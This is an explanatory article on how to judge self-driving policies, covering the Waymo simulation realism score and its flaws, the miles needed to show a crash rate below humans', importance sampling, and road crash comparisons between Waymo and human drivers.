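Suppose the real car drives slowly for 60 steps and fast for 20, and the simulated car is in the slow bin 70 percent of the time and in the fast bin 20 percent. The likelihood is 0.7^0.75 × 0.2^0.25, or 0.51. If the simulations copied the real drive exactly, it would be 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25, or 0.57. A perfect copy scores below 1 because the method doesn't account for when each speed occurred. Montali and colleagues designed it this way so that a simulated car could brake a second later than the real one without lowering its score.

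The final score is the weighted mean of all the measures, averaged over the scenes. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other measure. On the 2023 test, a random policy scored 0.155 and cars that kept a constant velocity scored 0.287. The best entry scored 0.645, and the real recordings, submitted as if they were simulations, scored 0.722.

The 2023 results also show errors compounding. One Waymo baseline used a motion prediction model trained in open loop. It scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second, which made it act on its own earlier outputs more often. The winning team was the only one to train its model in closed loop.

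Waymo ran its latest formal competition from 31 March to 22 May 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Its *Challenges* page lists none for 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.7852 for a model that predicts traffic one short movement at a time. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation* page, a third-party collection of results, ranks another model of this type, SMART-R1, first on the 2025 benchmark with 0.7858. The difference of 0.0006 is almost no evidence that one model drives better than the other. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, because Waymo has since added red lights and changed how it calculates speeds and detects collisions.

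*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a traffic model on the realism score itself. A whole group of simulations gets a single score, so the method judges each simulation by how the score changes when that simulation is left out. The paper reports state-of-the-art realism, but, as with IRL-VLA, the model was trained on the score used to evaluate it, so a high result partly shows that training converged.

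### What a high realism score means for safety

A high score means the simulated road users behave like the recorded ones, including their mistakes. That is desirable for the traffic around a car under test. Montali and colleagues note that distracted drivers exist and that a poor driving policy should sometimes crash into simulated cars. Some entrants discarded simulated futures that contained collisions, which can also remove crashes the tested car caused and make it look safer than it is.

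Copying human mistakes is the wrong goal for the tested car itself. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse calculated the score of an imaginary driver that follows the recorded human paths exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2 percent of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3 percent left the road. She thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. If so, a policy can gain points by reproducing those errors.

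Choosing among trained policies by realism alone can also favor one that crashes more. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with policies trained by self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. The model trained on human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more and completed fewer tasks than the self-play policy that also used a little human data, which scored 0.725. Self-play without human data scored 0.68 on realism.

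The realism score is also a poor measure of how bad a policy's crashes are, because each simulation counts as either with or without a collision. Cornelisse puts the weight of collisions at 25 percent. She added artificial collisions to perfect copies of collision-free recordings, which had scored 0.82. One collision in each of the 32 simulations reduced the score to 0.57, but a collision at every step of a single simulation barely changed it. With only one simulation in 32 affected, the loss works out to 0.25/32, or about 0.008, whether the car touches another for a tenth of a second or for all eight seconds.

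Cornelisse recommends hard constraints against collisions and leaving the road, with human-likeness scored separately. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* partly meets this recommendation by reporting separate event rates. These rates cover all valid road users in the scene, while the official score covers a selection that favours those with long recordings.

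Planning benchmarks are closer to what a safety evaluator needs, because they test the car that has to reach a destination. For example, nuPlan is a closed-loop benchmark whose measures include collisions, time to collision, comfort and staying on the drivable area. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* notes that most of these measures are checks against a threshold or a constraint. The paper prefers Waymo's score because it aims for human-like driving, but such checks are an advantage when judging safety. Some recent driving benchmarks are open-loop. Waymo's *E2E Driving* challenge gives a model 12 seconds of driving data, including camera images, and evaluates the path it predicts for the next eight seconds, so the model's errors never affect the situations it faces later.

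Combining such measures into one number again requires choosing weights. Suppose one planner crashes in 2 percent of scenes and covers 99 percent of its route on average, while another never crashes but covers 90 percent. With equal weights on the share of scenes without a crash and the share of the route covered, the first scores 0.985 and the second 0.95. The second scores higher only if freedom from crashes gets more than about 82 percent of the weight. The simulations don't determine the weights, so the evaluator should publish the crash rate and route coverage separately.

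All these results also depend on how the simulated traffic reacts. Suppose a recorded driver held 25 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed, and the policy slows to 20 metres per second. If the car behind replays its recording, it closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the policy's car after four seconds, although most real drivers would brake. Montali and colleagues say replaying recordings therefore makes other drivers seem much too aggressive, while common rule-based cars are too accommodating. A policy that pushes into small gaps may look safe among rule-based cars because they make room for it.

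A high realism score doesn't prove that the traffic reacts correctly either. Entrants to the Waymo challenge simulate the tested car as well as the traffic, so the score doesn't show how their traffic would respond to someone else's policy. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the traffic models with driving policies that the entrants don't control. Until such tests are common, an evaluator can run the policy among replayed, rule-based and learned cars and report the crash rate for each. If the three rates differ widely, the result depends more on the traffic model than on the policy.

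The challenge also leaves out any road user who appears after the simulation starts, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van or a car that emerges from a hidden side road. An evaluator has to add such scenes separately, because a policy that never slows down when its view is blocked would lose no points for hitting a road user who isn't simulated.

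## How much driving it takes to show a low crash rate

Simulated crash rates can show which of two policies crashes less, but not whether either is safe enough for the road. The usual standard for that is the human crash rate, which is so low that no feature table in this field covers enough driving to test a policy against it.

### Human crash rates by severity

Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), a research note from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Police recorded 6.18 million crashes over that distance. Of these, 1.68 million injured people without killing anyone, and 36,297 killed at least one person.

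Dividing crashes by miles understates how often a single driver crashes, because many crashes involve two or more vehicles. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. To judge one policy, we therefore need the number of vehicles involved in crashes, which the National Safety Council (NSC) lists from NHTSA's data.

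| Severity, US 2024 | Vehicles involved | Average miles per involvement | Crash-free miles needed | Hours at 56 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 55,620 | 59 million | 177 million | 3.2 million |
| Non-fatal injury | 3,074,500 | 1.07 million | 3.2 million | 57,000 |
| All police-reported | 10,945,000 | 301,000 | 900,000 | 16,000 |

The fourth column applies the rule of three from earlier. To show with 95 percent confidence that it crashes no more often than the average human, a policy has to drive about three times the average human distance between crashes without having one. The last column converts this distance into hours at the speed of the car in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, where each demonstration covered less than two miles. For fatal crashes, that is about 360 years of non-stop driving.

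The same figures show that even a very small difference in the collision feature would matter. If every police-reported crash involved half a second of contact, an average American driving at the simulator's speed would have a collision share of about 0.00000003. The 2004 table has four decimal places, so it would show 0.0000 both for this driver and for one who crashed 1,000 times as often.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) was the first well-known statement of the problem. It concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries. RAND's commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the driving needed for deaths at 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving around the clock more than 12 years. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality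 Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives nearly the same figure, 272 million. RAND's figure is higher than the 177 million in the table because it is based on deaths per mile of all traffic, while the table counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

A crash-free run is also hard to achieve, even for a safe policy. A policy as safe as the average driver has a 5 percent chance of covering 177 million miles without a fatal crash, and one twice as safe has only a 22 percent chance. If the evaluator allows some crashes, the test needs more miles. Average drivers would be in 12 fatal crashes over 710 million miles. A policy with half their rate would be in about 6, and the upper 95 percent limit for a count of 6 is 11.8, just low enough to show that its rate is below the human one. Showing a rate only 20 percent below the human one would take about 4 billion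 miles.

### Ways to need fewer miles

The simplest way to reduce the distance is to count milder crashes. People have 197 police-reported crashes for every fatal one, so testing against all police-reported crashes instead of fatal ones cuts the distance by a factor of nearly 200. But the evaluator has to assume that the policy's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than people's. That assumption would fail for a policy that never scrapes a parked car but doesn't detect pedestrians at night.

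Driverless cars have a different mix of crashes than human drivers do. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the mandatory crash reports from US operators into the categories of a national sample of police reports. The share of driverless crashes that involved no other vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. We therefore can't assume that the ratios between types of crash for human drivers also hold for driverless cars, though these differences don't show that driverless crashes are deadlier.

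Near misses are more frequent still. A common measure is time to collision, the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. Suppose that one in 1,000 of human drivers' near misses ends in a police-reported crash. They then have a near miss every 301 miles on average, and a policy could show that its near-miss rate is no higher by driving 900 miles without one. But a policy that brakes late and turns one near miss in ten into a crash could have as many near misses as human drivers do and still crash 100 times as often.

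Time to collision also misses some dangerous driving. A car two metres behind another at the same speed isn't closing the gap, so its time to collision is infinite. A policy that fails to detect cyclists may have no near misses before it hits one.

An evaluator can instead put the car straight into dangerous scenes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, did this with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills they tested for and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. A bad driver can fail such a test quickly, but passing is weaker evidence because the test covers only the dangers that somebody included.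 An evaluator also can't use the result to estimate crashes per mile without knowing how often each scene occurs on real roads.

Importance sampling uses that knowledge to turn crashes in a deliberately dangerous simulation back into an ordinary crash rate. The simulator draws each scene x with probability q(x) instead of its real probability p(x), and each crash counts as p(x)/q(x) of a crash. The average comes out right because

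Σ p(x)·C(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·C(x)

where C(x) is the policy's probability of crashing in scene x. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the policy crashes in one such cut-in out of 100. Its real rate is one crash per million miles, so ten crashes would take about 10 million miles of ordinary simulation. If the simulator makes sharp cut-ins 1,000 times as common, the policy meets 1,000 of them in 10,000 miles and crashes about ten times. Each crash counts as a thousandth, which gives 0.01 crashes in 10,000 miles, or one per million.

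The reduction in test driving depends on an accurate p(x), the probability of each scene in real driving. If p(x) assumes that sharp cut-ins happen once every 10,000 miles but they happen once every 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, however many simulations the evaluator runs. And if q(x), the probability of sampling a scene for simulation, is zero for some dangerous scene, the estimate omits its crashes.

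Evidence gathered before the road test can also reduce the distance needed. A reply on the System Safety mailing list, under the subject *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would put a car on the road without reasons to trust it, so evaluators should ask how much the miles add to that trust. For example, suppose design reviews and simulations lead an evaluator to give a policy a 90 percent chance of having a tenth of the human rate of fatal crashes and a 10 percent chance of having twice the human rate. After 59 million miles without a fatal crash, a third of the distance in the table, the chance of the lower rate rises to 98 percent. Starting from 50 percent, it would rise only to 87 percent. Most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, and a close match in features is weak support for a figure like 90 percent.

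### What the road data show so far

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Their study is a preprint that they have submitted to a journal. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel between 2021 and 2024, against about 222 billion miles by people in the same urban areas. These are some of the results, with rates per million miles:

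| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
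| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 (no interval given) |

Fifty million miles is plenty for the first two rows, but for cyclists the true ratio could be from about a third to nearly four. The zero in the last row is very weak evidence, because at the human rate in these areas we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a 33 percent chance of none.

To make the two sides comparable, Teoh and colleagues left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Operators also report trivial bumps that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted doubtful cases as reportable.

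*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95 percent reduction corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. An exact confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or 1 to 15 percent of the benchmark.

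At the national rate, average drivers would be in about 4.6 fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo had been in none over that distance, that would be enough to show a lower rate. With one fatal crash, the upper limit would be 4.7, just above 4.6, so the data would not show a lower rate. The headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

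### Objections to the comparison

Sorting the crash reports by hand is the most obvious weakness. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents, without sorting, would put Waymo's rate 83 percent above the human one. But for the two rates to be equal, the researchers must have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 incidents they excluded, or 45 percent. Across all the companies in the study, police were involved in 16 percent of the rejected incidents.

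The human benchmark is just as uncertain. The IIHS study puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate for crashes that people don't report, and it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Waymo's website also shows a higher injury rate for its own cars than the IIHS study does, probably because Waymo counts every alleged injury. Across all cities, the two sources still report almost the same reduction, 81 and 82 percent.

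Injury figures make driverless cars seem to drive better than they do, because some of the cars are empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in injuries per crash between driverless cars and human drivers. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but an evaluator judging how well a policy drives should also look at crashes of all severities.

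Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a car safe. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Drivers of newer cars with modern safety features are easier to separate out. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 percent below those of all drivers and 90 percent below those of drivers in the latest cars.

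These results don't apply to other policies. Cruise, a Waymo competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly reportable, but they couldn't calculate a rate because only Waymo had usable mileage figures. The same problem arises whenever a company retrains its policy, since the old miles count for the new version only if it is no more dangerous than the old one.

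### What regulators and safety cases ask for

In the United States, a federal order requires operators to report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report miles driven. The regulator can therefore use the crash reports to look for defects, but not to work out how often a company's cars crash per mile. IIHS recommends requiring mileage reports, broken down by month, place and type of operation.

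Evidence from before release goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo says its safety case describes the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. The company decides separately on each new software version. It uses the crash statistics to check this process later, not to define what is safe enough.

Before release, Waymo measures its system's collision avoidance against that of a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. Meeting this standard doesn't require a policy to drive like any human, and a policy that exactly matched an ordinary driver's feature expectations could still fail it.
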